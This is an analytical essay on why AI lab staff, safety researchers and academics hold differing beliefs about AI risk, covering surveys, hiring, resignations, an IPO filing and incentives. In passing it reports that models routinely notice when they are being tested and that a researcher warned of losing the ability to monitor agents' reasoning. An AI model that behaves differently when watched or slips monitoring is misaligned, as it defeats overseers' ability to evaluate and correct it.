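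Sorting people into groups biases a combined forecast only if one group makes more than its share of the predictions. AGI researchers and futurists made 19 of the 41 predictions in the table. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically. AI Impacts concluded that combined forecasts were probably too early by something like decades. Grace also warned that differences between the groups make the overall median especially sensitive (*Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, 2015).

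But AI Impacts could not rule out that AGI researchers knew more. The futurists gave equally early dates without necessarily having technical training, which is some evidence against this, though there were only six of them. AI Impacts also mentions a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, in which computer scientists and other academics seemed to hold similar views. That would count against strong selection into computer science, but AI Impacts hadn't examined the survey in detail.

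The dataset also combines predictions made over at least 12 years, and people with a striking date in mind may have been more likely to publish one. Published researchers have since changed their forecasts, and their 50% date in the latest AI Impacts survey, 2042, is halfway between the two groups' old medians. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that the AGI researchers weren't merely more optimistic.

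### Applying and being hired

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent safety researchers say the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, drew them into the field, including his long *Harry Potter* fan fiction. They knew the arguments before they took the job. Until recently, joining the field also meant facing social disapproval. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics had dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. Few people would have joined despite this unless they were already fairly convinced.

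This kind of selection has probably weakened. Saphra says AI safety is now a very popular subject, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Some of the new applicants presumably want a good career in a growing field and have no firm view about catastrophe.

However, selection by the people who choose among applicants may have become stronger. MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. If a programme admits one applicant in twenty, and one in ten shares the mentors' views, the mentors could fill every place twice over with people who agree with them. They may well choose on research ability alone, but mentors with few applicants couldn't have been so selective about opinions.

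Labs also influence who applies by publishing what they believe. Anyone considering Anthropic can read its *Core Views on AI Safety*, and those who find it absurd may never apply. Interview questions about values could also select for beliefs about risk, even if the interviewer doesn't care what candidates predict. If a lab asks candidates how they would weigh a product launch against a safety concern, someone who thinks the risk is negligible will find it harder to give an answer that sounds sincere. Interviewers may also feel that a like-minded candidate fits in better.

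No lab appears to have published data on what its successful and rejected applicants believed, so it's hard to tell how much selection by belief matters. The theory is also difficult to disprove, because if hiring records showed no preference for believers, someone could still suggest that the preference operated in a subtler way.

Employees also choose between labs. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. In his resignation post, quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, also finds Anthropic's technical staff more aware of the dangers than those at other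 labs, though he says much of the company assumes it will muddle through. If worried people leave OpenAI for Anthropic, the two companies' staffs will differ more in opinion, but the average among all frontier-lab staff will stay the same.

Coxon's history shows how hard it is to tell when someone became worried about AI. Before he worked in AI, he belonged to London's "rationalists", an intellectual community, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Rationalists have discussed AI risk for many years, partly because of Yudkowsky, so Coxon may have already been worried when he joined OpenAI. But he then spent three years making models more capable, and friends didn't think he was especially likely to quit on ethical grounds. He probably knew the arguments early and grew more alarmed while doing the work.

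### Who rises

There is very little evidence about promotion. Current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers said that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report republished by The Jerusalem Post. If celebration leads to promotion, the people with the most influence will tend to come from capabilities work. They won't necessarily be less worried than others, as Coxon's case shows.

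Some safety leaders have moved to other work within their company. OpenAI's Preparedness team tracked catastrophic risks from the company's models. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 to become an "intern" on a healthcare team, and said he was glad to be building again. Such moves can reduce the influence of safety staff without changing anyone's opinion. But Marks's impression that senior employees are more concerned suggests that worrying about AI risk doesn't stop people from being promoted.

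### Who leaves

In Schneider's 1987 model, people who don't fit an organisation leave. At a frontier lab, that might include both people who think the company is endangering everyone and people who are tired of hearing about superintelligence because they find the idea silly. We therefore can't tell from the model whether departures raise or lower the average risk estimate among staff.

Suppose a lab has 100 employees, of whom 20 put the risk at 2%, 60 at 15% and 20 at 60%. The average estimate is about 21%. If half of the 2% group leaves, the average rises to about 24%. If half of the 60% group leaves instead, it falls to about 17%. If half of both groups leave, it falls only to 19%, but the lab loses much of its disagreement.

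Lab staff still disagree about AI risk. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reports that some want to stop training new models, while others believe humans will always be able to outsmart and control AI. Constant recruitment may bring in new opinions faster than departures remove them. Companies also have a reason to keep their critics content. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that they fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent.

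The departures we know most about are those of alarmed people. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists several of them, and others have explained themselves elsewhere:

| Person | Job and departure | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining, then safety for a week; Anthropic, September 2026 | Both his employers were "gambling with our lives" | The Free Press Journal |
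| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research; Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set aside what matters most | NDTV |
| David Robinson | Lead writer of safety reports; OpenAI, October 2026 | Companies aren't nearly careful enough | Mowshowitz |
| Jan Leike | Co-lead of the team on controlling smarter-than-human AI; OpenAI, 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | NDTV |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance and alignment researcher; OpenAI, 2024 | Lost trust in leaders' ability to manage superintelligence | NDTV |
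| William Saunders | Safety researcher; OpenAI, 2024 | A culture that made thorough safety testing difficult | NDTV |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher; OpenAI, 2024 | Found the company more siloed and its direction harder to shape | The Jerusalem Post |

These reasons are mostly about how a company behaves and are weaker evidence of the person's risk estimate. Mowshowitz notes that Robinson isn't especially worried about human extinction. A frustrated employee in almost any industry might give the same reason as Campbell. NDTV also includes Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, and attributes his departure to disagreements over safety, but doesn't quote him saying so.

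This list can't show how many people leave because they are alarmed, since reporters compile such lists by looking for resignations that came with warnings. *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026), for example, counts Coxon and nine others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the labs employed 5,000 researchers and engineers and lost 10% of them a year, about 1,250 people would have left in two and a half years, and ten would be less than 1% of them. Engineers who leave because they find the mission overblown rarely post an explanation, and newspapers would be unlikely to print one.

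The list also leaves out some alarmed people. Kokotajlo risked losing valuable equity by refusing to sign an exit agreement that would have restricted what he could say. Colleagues who signed may have had the same concerns and kept quiet. Others moved to a competitor without a public warning. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and for the start-up Thinking Machines six months later. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November 2024 and also joined Thinking Machines. We can't infer much about their beliefs from these moves, because a safety researcher might change employers for more money, a better team or a safer company.

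Sometimes the company decides who leaves. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, said a manager had blamed the way he communicated with the organisation, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach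 of trust’*.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI has kept the details of its investigation private. Removing three people hardly changes the average opinion at a large company, but the dismissals could have a larger effect on what the remaining staff are willing to say. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. If so, a survey inside OpenAI might now understate staff concern.

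### Twelve interviews

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at frominside.ai. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". The interviews are credible evidence of the speakers' own opinions, but even sincere interviews can give a misleading picture of a workforce.

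The project's makers acknowledge that they approached people through their own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania, a Czech technology site. They had recorded 22 interviews and at first released 12, which may differ from the other ten. Only one of the 12 speakers, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, and he had already left, although Coxon and Mowshowitz both describe the company's staff as unusually aware of the danger. The number of speakers from each company therefore reflects who knew the makers and felt free to talk, and is weak evidence of opinion there.

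If a lab employs 5,000 people and only 1% of them think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, that is still 50 people, more than twice the number needed for all 22 interviews. The series would look the same if half of the staff held that view.

Viewers may also count the same person more than once. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Nanda signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, in which AI company employees asked for the freedom to raise concerns publicly. Kokotajlo, who also appears in the videos, contributed to that campaign. Someone who sees the letter, the interviews and a news story about resignations is therefore hearing partly from the same few people.

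Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of what she says because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Speakers in the videos also said their fears were sincere and not marketing, according to The Jerusalem Post. Even if they were sincere, they may not be a representative sample.

The interviews are more useful as evidence about why people stay. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk, and that his leaving wouldn't stop the companies from building these systems. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. If other safety staff reason as Nanda does, a lab will lose both those who think the danger is small and those who think nothing they do there will help. Those who remain will tend to believe that the risk is serious but that technical work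 can reduce it. This would make safety staff at labs look more hopeful than safety practitioners elsewhere, even if the job hadn't changed anyone's mind.

### Selection among the sceptics

Critics of AI safety researchers often point out that people who think the risk is negligible don't become safety researchers. Selection also affects the groups they are compared with. A professional forecaster or computer science professor who comes to think AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to work on the problem full time. If they leave, the average risk estimate among their remaining colleagues falls.

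The size of this effect depends on how many people move relative to the size of the group they leave. Suppose 20,000 researchers have a mean risk estimate of 18.3%, as in the latest AI Impacts survey, and another 1,000, with a mean estimate of 40%, have left for safety work. Including those who left would raise the mean only to 19.3%. Two-ended selection therefore can't explain much of the gap between academics and safety leaders unless far more people have moved.

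This selection effect could matter more in a small group. Suppose 80 superforecasters put the risk at 1% on average, and ten equally good forecasters who put it at 25% had gone into AI safety. Including those ten would raise the average to 3.7%. The median would change much less, because adding ten people at the top moves the middle by only five places. Most surveys report medians, so this problem affects their results fairly little.

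Safety researchers who decide that the risk is small have less reason to stay in the field, and after a few years elsewhere they may count as ordinary engineers or academics. Their departure raises the average estimate of risk among those who remain. Anyone who discounts safety researchers' opinions because of who chose the job should also ask who left forecasting or academia, and how many people left safety research because they were no longer worried.

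## What pay, funding and status reward

Pay can influence what people say and believe about AI, and whether they stay in their jobs. Lab staff own shares in their employers, and many safety researchers depend on a few donors. Academics have built careers on methods and problems that rapid progress in large models could make less important. Nobody seems to have measured how much these incentives change opinions, but we can work out which opinions they reward.

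| Group | Main rewards | Timeline favoured | Risk estimate favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | Salary and shares | Short | Disputed |
| Safety practitioners outside labs | Grants from a few donors | Short enough to justify work now | High |
| Academics | Publications, public grants, respect of peers | Long, at least for large models | Low, or less urgent than present harms |

### Shares and fast progress

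Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each in November 2026, and they began trading the next day at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

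These plans make sense only if AI keeps improving and customers buy far more of it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's pre-sale filing, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An employee who decided that progress was about to stall would therefore have to accept that her own shares were overpriced.

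It is less clear what shareholders gain from talk of catastrophe. If AI kills everyone, shares and cash are equally worthless, so an investor who puts that risk at 10% has no reason to prefer cash because of it. Mowshowitz makes the same point in comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds. Smaller disasters, public anger and new laws affect share prices. A warning could lower them by making regulation more likely, or raise them by convincing customers that the product is powerful.

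### Are the warnings marketing?

Sceptics claim that warnings about AI risk advertise the product by making it seem powerful. Another version of the claim is that the warnings are a bid for rules that only large companies can afford, which economists call regulatory capture.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. LeCun made a similar accusation that year against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that drew attention away from more urgent problems.

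Warnings about AI risk can benefit a large developer commercially if they lead to rules that burden smaller competitors more. A rule that cost every AI developer $20 million a year would take 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million. It would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, which was about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Warnings can also help to sell a product directly. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, while reportedly preparing to sell shares, Fortune (2026) commented that the decision could pay off in the long run.

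However, a company that wanted only protection from small competitors would ask for paperwork and oppose limits on its own training. The July petition asked for tools to slow the most advanced developers, and Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. A company can still make such calls without slowing down itself. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but that other measures to slow development had to apply across the industry. The Jerusalem Post points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models in the month when their leaders endorsed slowing down. Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much coordination problems explain their behaviour.

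Marketing also can't explain why many people with nothing to sell are worried. University researchers such as Hinton and Bengio have given warnings similar to the labs', and the median published researcher put the risk at 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and at 10% in the next. Legg and Altman wrote about the danger years before their companies had a product.

Some lab employees say things that their employers would be unlikely to use as advertising. A company that used fear to sell its products would want to convey that AI is dangerous but that it has the danger under control. Hubinger agreed that AI is dangerous but wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to The State of AI, a small news site. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Anthropic, by contrast, responded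 to Coxon's resignation by pointing to its safety tests and its policy on when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

These statements make it unlikely that staff are just saying what their company tells them to say. They are weaker evidence that speaking out harms staff, because nobody has reported that Hubinger or Ceron Uribe lost anything by doing so.

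### Warnings to investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company can sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

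Anthropic's discussion of existential risk in a document for investors seems to be strong evidence against the claim that such talk is marketing, because lying to investors carries more legal risk than lying in an interview. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the document and the underwriters over a material falsehood or omission. The State of AI argues that existential risk had been easy for Anthropic to discuss for five years, because it set the company apart from competitors. Its officers and directors then had to sign a document that discussed it.

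But the law punishes companies mainly for understating risks. Investors who lose money can sue over a danger the company left out, but have little to complain about if it exaggerated one, so lawyers advise companies to list everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The legal threat makes it unlikely that Anthropic privately considers the danger negligible, but the company may still consider it very small.

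The warning is also conditional and gives no probability. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), another sentence attributes catastrophic or existential risks to AI that isn't developed and deployed responsibly. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could agree with that, and so could Hubinger, who puts it above one in ten.

Anthropic's more specific admissions are better evidence. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes a draft of a document in which Anthropic told investors that models may be aware of being tested, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. Anthropic also wrote that insurers, perhaps even the whole industry together, might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Neither statement makes the company more attractive to customers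 or investors. Both suggest that it takes the possibility of a very large accident seriously, though neither implies extinction.

The warnings didn't put investors off. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, and it raised a record $81.3 billion. Some buyers may have dismissed the warnings as routine legal language, and others may have taken them as a sign that the technology was powerful. We can't tell what the shares would have sold for without the warnings, so the sale doesn't show whether frightening investors costs a company money.

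### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

A costly signal is an action that someone would be unlikely to take without holding the belief it expresses. Amodei's promise on the day of Anthropic's listing to take "as long as is necessary" over safety, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, will cost the company nothing until a delay loses it money. Its use of computing power is a better test. Anthropic said that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. This looks low for a company whose staff talk about extinction, though safety work may need researchers more than computers.

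Individuals are sometimes willing to give up more. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, when the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and warned them that they could otherwise lose shares they had already earned. He refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, and he has said that they made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms in May, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo therefore kept his, though he could not have known this when he refused to sign.

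Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, so he left with none, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). Nobody has published what he would have received. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so unlike Kokotajlo, he wasn't risking most of what he had. Coxon told Mills he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His OpenAI shares give him an interest in that company's success, but he accused both companies of recklessness. He has also said the financial cost barely affected his decision, according to The Free Press Journal.

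How much a sacrifice tells us depends on what the person gained by making it. Suppose that an employee would lose *c* by resigning with a public warning and gain *f* in attention and job offers. If she sincerely thinks the company is endangering everyone, she also gains *b*, the relief of no longer taking part. An insincere employee resigns if:

f > c

A sincere one resigns if:

f + b > c

The resignation therefore distinguishes between them only if *c* is greater than *f*. For Kokotajlo this is very plausible, because few people would bet most of their wealth on becoming well known. Coxon could hardly have expected his post to draw more than 115 million views, and as a pretraining researcher at a leading lab he already had excellent career prospects. So both men were very probably sincere.

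A sincere warning can still be wrong. In 2011 some followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping spent their savings because he had told them that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. Other people can check part of the evidence behind Coxon's warning. He told Mills that models now routinely notice when people are testing them, and Anthropic told investors the same. But he was also worried that the company would compromise safety to beat competitors, which he hadn't seen it do. That worry was a judgement about how people behave under pressure, on which a pretraining researcher has no special authority.

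People on the other side of the argument make sacrifices too. A professor who turns down a lab's offer because she thinks the company's claims are exaggerated may give up far more than Coxon did, but her decision won't make the news. A sacrifice can show that someone means what they say, but the cases reporters have noticed can't show which belief more people are willing to make sacrifices for.

### Who pays for safety research

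Much of the money for AI safety work outside companies and governments has come from a small group of donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and considers AI one of the main threats to humanity. Open Philanthropy, the largest, has funded many of the field's organisations and some of the research on what experts believe. A researcher who concludes that the risk is negligible removes the reason for her next grant, and she may have few other donors to ask.

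Some researchers told Scientific American that the effective altruism movement might have influenced the questions in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a group that Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds have both supported. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected that some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine that beats humans at every task. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that more and more people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should set the agenda for AI.

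Grace replied that existential risk deserved at least one survey, that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people assume. This is a reasonable defence of the staff, but donors can influence a survey without affecting anyone's honesty, because they decide which questions someone gets paid to ask. Funding doesn't directly change the answers, since the respondents don't work for AI Impacts. The 2023 median of 5% came from a question about future AI advances in general, so Dietterich's objection to the assumption applies to other parts of the survey. His remark that most respondents probably hadn't analysed the risk carefully is more damaging, but it would be just as true if someone else had funded the survey.

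Some donors to safety work also have financial ties to the labs. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also invested. Mowshowitz explains that a special class of employee votes at Anthropic depends almost entirely on how many shares staff have pledged to charity. These ties may grow if some of those shares go to AI safety, because organisations that criticise labs will then depend partly on Anthropic's value.

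However, individual researchers with the skills to study large models can usually earn much more at a lab, so it is hard to argue that a safety researcher at a non-profit believes in the danger for the salary. The non-profits have a stronger financial incentive to believe in it than their employees do, because they need the next grant to survive. Studies in other sciences have found that industry funding can affect published results, and charitable funding could do the same.

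### What universities reward

Academics have the opposite interest from shareholders. A professor who has spent 20 years on a method that needs little data will find that expertise less valuable if bigger models solve the same problems. Most universities can't afford to train a frontier model, so if progress depends mainly on scale, much of the important work will happen outside universities. Academics who believe that current methods will soon stop improving can expect their own work to matter again.

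Researchers who study discrimination, privacy or AI's effects on workers compete for attention and money with those who study existential risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left the leading AI ethics conferences out of its survey. If she is right, the survey missed many of the researchers with the strongest professional incentive to call extinction a distraction. They may also have the best grounds for saying so, since they study harms that have already happened.

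Most of these incentives can change. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a grant programme for AI safety with money from Open Philanthropy, which made it easier for academics to fund research on these risks. Some professors hold shares in AI companies or work for them part-time, which gives them the same interest in fast progress as lab employees. Nobody seems to have compared the grants of academics who worry about extinction with those of academics who don't, so the size of the funding pressure is unknown.

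### Saying a thing and believing it

Incentives can produce strategic statements, which the speaker doesn't believe, and motivated beliefs, which the speaker holds sincerely because they are convenient.

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review experiments on motivated beliefs in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). With colleagues, they assigned pairs of students to play plaintiff and defendant in a case based on a Texas trial, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence. Each then privately guessed the judge's award, with a small bonus for a close guess, and the pair tried to negotiate a settlement before legal costs used up the money.

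When students learned their roles before reading the evidence, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they read the evidence first, the gap was about $6,900 and only 6% failed. Lying in the private guess would only have reduced a student's chance of a bonus, so most of the difference must have been sincere. More than three fifths of the $18,500 gap came from students reading the evidence when they already knew which side they were on.

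Lab staff and academics also read the evidence on AI after learning which side they are on. New employees usually know what their shares depend on before they see any internal results, and professors know which methods built their reputation before they read about a new model. Prizes for accuracy as small as the students' bonus won't remove this kind of bias. In another experiment, the researchers asked some pairs of students to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who didn't make a list.

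The students could not find out what the judge had decided while they were forming their opinions. Lab staff likewise cannot check their estimates of catastrophic risk against an outcome, but they can soon check their forecasts about next month's model. Motives therefore have more room to influence their risk estimates than their short-term forecasts.

Many lab staff have high estimates of the danger, although simple self-serving bias would lead them to underestimate it, because few people want to believe that their work might kill everyone. They could keep both the high estimate and the job by believing that their employer handles the danger better than anyone else would. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports Coxon's charge that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence because it thought itself the only responsible lab. Coxon also told Mills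 that the company sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Anthropic's founders presented even the sale of shares to investors as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

If Coxon is right, motivated reasoning at Anthropic affects employees' trust in the company more than their estimates of AI risk. He spent only four months there, and that trust could be justified, since one lab may be more careful than another. But employees have a reason to think well of their employer, so their agreement that Anthropic can be trusted deserves less weight than their agreement that AI is dangerous.

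The evidence that public statements about AI risk are not purely strategic is better, because some private messages match them. OpenAI's founders wrote to each other about the danger in emails they had no reason to expect anyone to publish, and the Anthropic employee who agreed with Coxon in a group chat was writing to colleagues.

### Concern that pay conceals

Incentives can also make lab staff seem less worried than they are. The agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign barred former OpenAI staff from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement. Anthropic had used similar terms in some exit agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in 2024 and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Until then, outsiders might have taken a former employee's silence as a lack of concern.

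Unvested shares have a similar effect without any contract. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares vested. This is consistent with people waiting for their money before they speak, although those who have stayed for years have also seen more. At Anthropic, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and must wait up to 180 days to sell most of the rest. Until about mid-May 2027, staff who alarm investors may be reducing the value of their own savings.

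Companies also soften what they say. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic substantially downplayed the danger in its filing, mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and understated how much it would pay for safety to sound like a normal company. He worries about extinction himself and may have wanted stronger language than the leaders' own beliefs support. But his reading fits the difference between Hubinger's estimate and the filing's cautious "could". Anthropic also declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about the filing, citing the rules that restrict what companies may say before a share sale.

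Shareholding therefore gives people reasons both to warn publicly about risk and to stay quiet, since a vivid warning can advertise the technology and a specific one can hurt the company. It more predictably encourages forecasts of rapid progress, because almost everyone who owns shares in a lab benefits when others believe them. If vesting and lock-ups have been keeping worried staff quiet, more of them are likely to speak out after May 2027, mostly after selling their shares.

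## Safety and capabilities staff in the same lab

An engineer who trains Claude and a researcher who tests it for dangerous behaviour both work for Anthropic, own its shares and can use its unreleased models. If the researcher thinks AI is more dangerous than the engineer does, pay and access to models are unlikely to be the main reason. The difference more probably comes from who chose which job, what people learn in each job, or which opinions earn respect in each team. Comparing a lab with a university can't narrow the explanations this way, because they differ in so many respects.

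Nobody appears to have published a survey of frontier-lab staff that reports beliefs by team. The evidence consists of resignations, public posts and a petition on which most signers didn't name their team.

### What each result would mean

Suppose, hypothetically, that a lab's safety staff put the risk of catastrophe at 25% on average and its capabilities staff put it at 15%. If their averages were 22% and 14% when they joined, selection into the role explains 8 of the 10 points and the jobs added 2. If both averages were 14%, the jobs explain the whole gap. In that case, safety staff might have read more arguments about risk, seen more tests in which models misbehaved, or learned that their team respects people who worry. A survey of current staff could not distinguish these cases, because it would find 25% and 15% in both.

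If safety and capabilities staff both put the risk at 20% on average, their beliefs probably had little to do with which role they chose. But this wouldn't count against selection into the company, because a lab that attracts worried people could fill both teams with them. It also wouldn't count against an effect of exposure, since both teams use the same models. Equal averages could hide opposite changes, if safety recruits arrived worried and relaxed as their methods worked, while engineers arrived relaxed and became alarmed by the pace of progress. Colleagues who talk every day may also come to agree, however different their views were at the start.

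Fear of AI is a reason to choose safety work, so self-selection would be least able to explain a lab where the capabilities staff were more worried than the safety staff. In such a lab, either the capabilities staff would have seen something alarming, or the safety staff would have come to trust methods they had developed themselves.

Asking staff about timelines as well as risk would help separate the effects of exposure and selection. Pretraining engineers are the first to see how well a new model predicts text, and safety researchers are often the first to see it misbehave. If this evidence changes minds, the engineers should have shorter timelines and the safety researchers should have higher risk estimates. Selection also predicts higher risk estimates among safety researchers, but it gives less reason to expect a difference in timelines, although people who believe in scaling may prefer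 to work on pretraining.

Colleagues differ in access and pay, however. A lab can limit the details of an unfinished model to the people building it, and its safety testers may get the model late. Rosie Campbell's complaint that OpenAI had become more siloed suggests access there became less equal. The value of an employee's shares depends on seniority and joining date, so a recently hired safety researcher may have much less money at stake than a long-serving engineer.

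### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune (2026) connects Sutskever's resignation to disputes over how much priority safety should get, which followed the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in November 2023.

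Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that he wanted far more effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever, who had been at OpenAI since its founding, said he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. The two men had led the same team with much the same access, yet their public accounts were very different. OpenAI was still asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it, so their private views may have been closer.

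The break-up is good evidence that a safety leader and the company's management disagreed about resources, but weaker evidence that they disagreed about the size of the danger. Two managers who both put the risk at 10% can want very different budgets for safety research if only one expects the research to work. And almost anyone who runs a research team wants more computing power for it, so Leike's complaint partly reflects his job.

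Sutskever's career is also hard to fit into a comparison of roles. He had spent most of it making neural networks more capable and moved to safety work only in 2023. His concern came before the role, since he and the other founders had begun writing to each other about the dangers of AI long before then. A survey would have counted him as a worried capabilities researcher in 2022 and as a worried safety researcher a year later, though he might have given the same answer both times.

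Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. If other worried safety staff did the same, a later survey would find a smaller gap in concern about AI risk between safety and capabilities staff at OpenAI.

### What staff said in September 2026

Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, announced his resignation from Anthropic. Less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. Hubinger also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

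Hubinger's claim about his colleagues, like the "could" in Anthropic's filing, is consistent with even a tiny risk, so colleagues who agree with it may not share his own 10% estimate. That estimate was Hubinger's alone and covers the years to 2036, but a summary in the L.A. Times attributed it to Anthropic's safety researchers in general and gave the period as "this decade". If the danger were spread evenly over the years to 2036, a 10% chance would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030.

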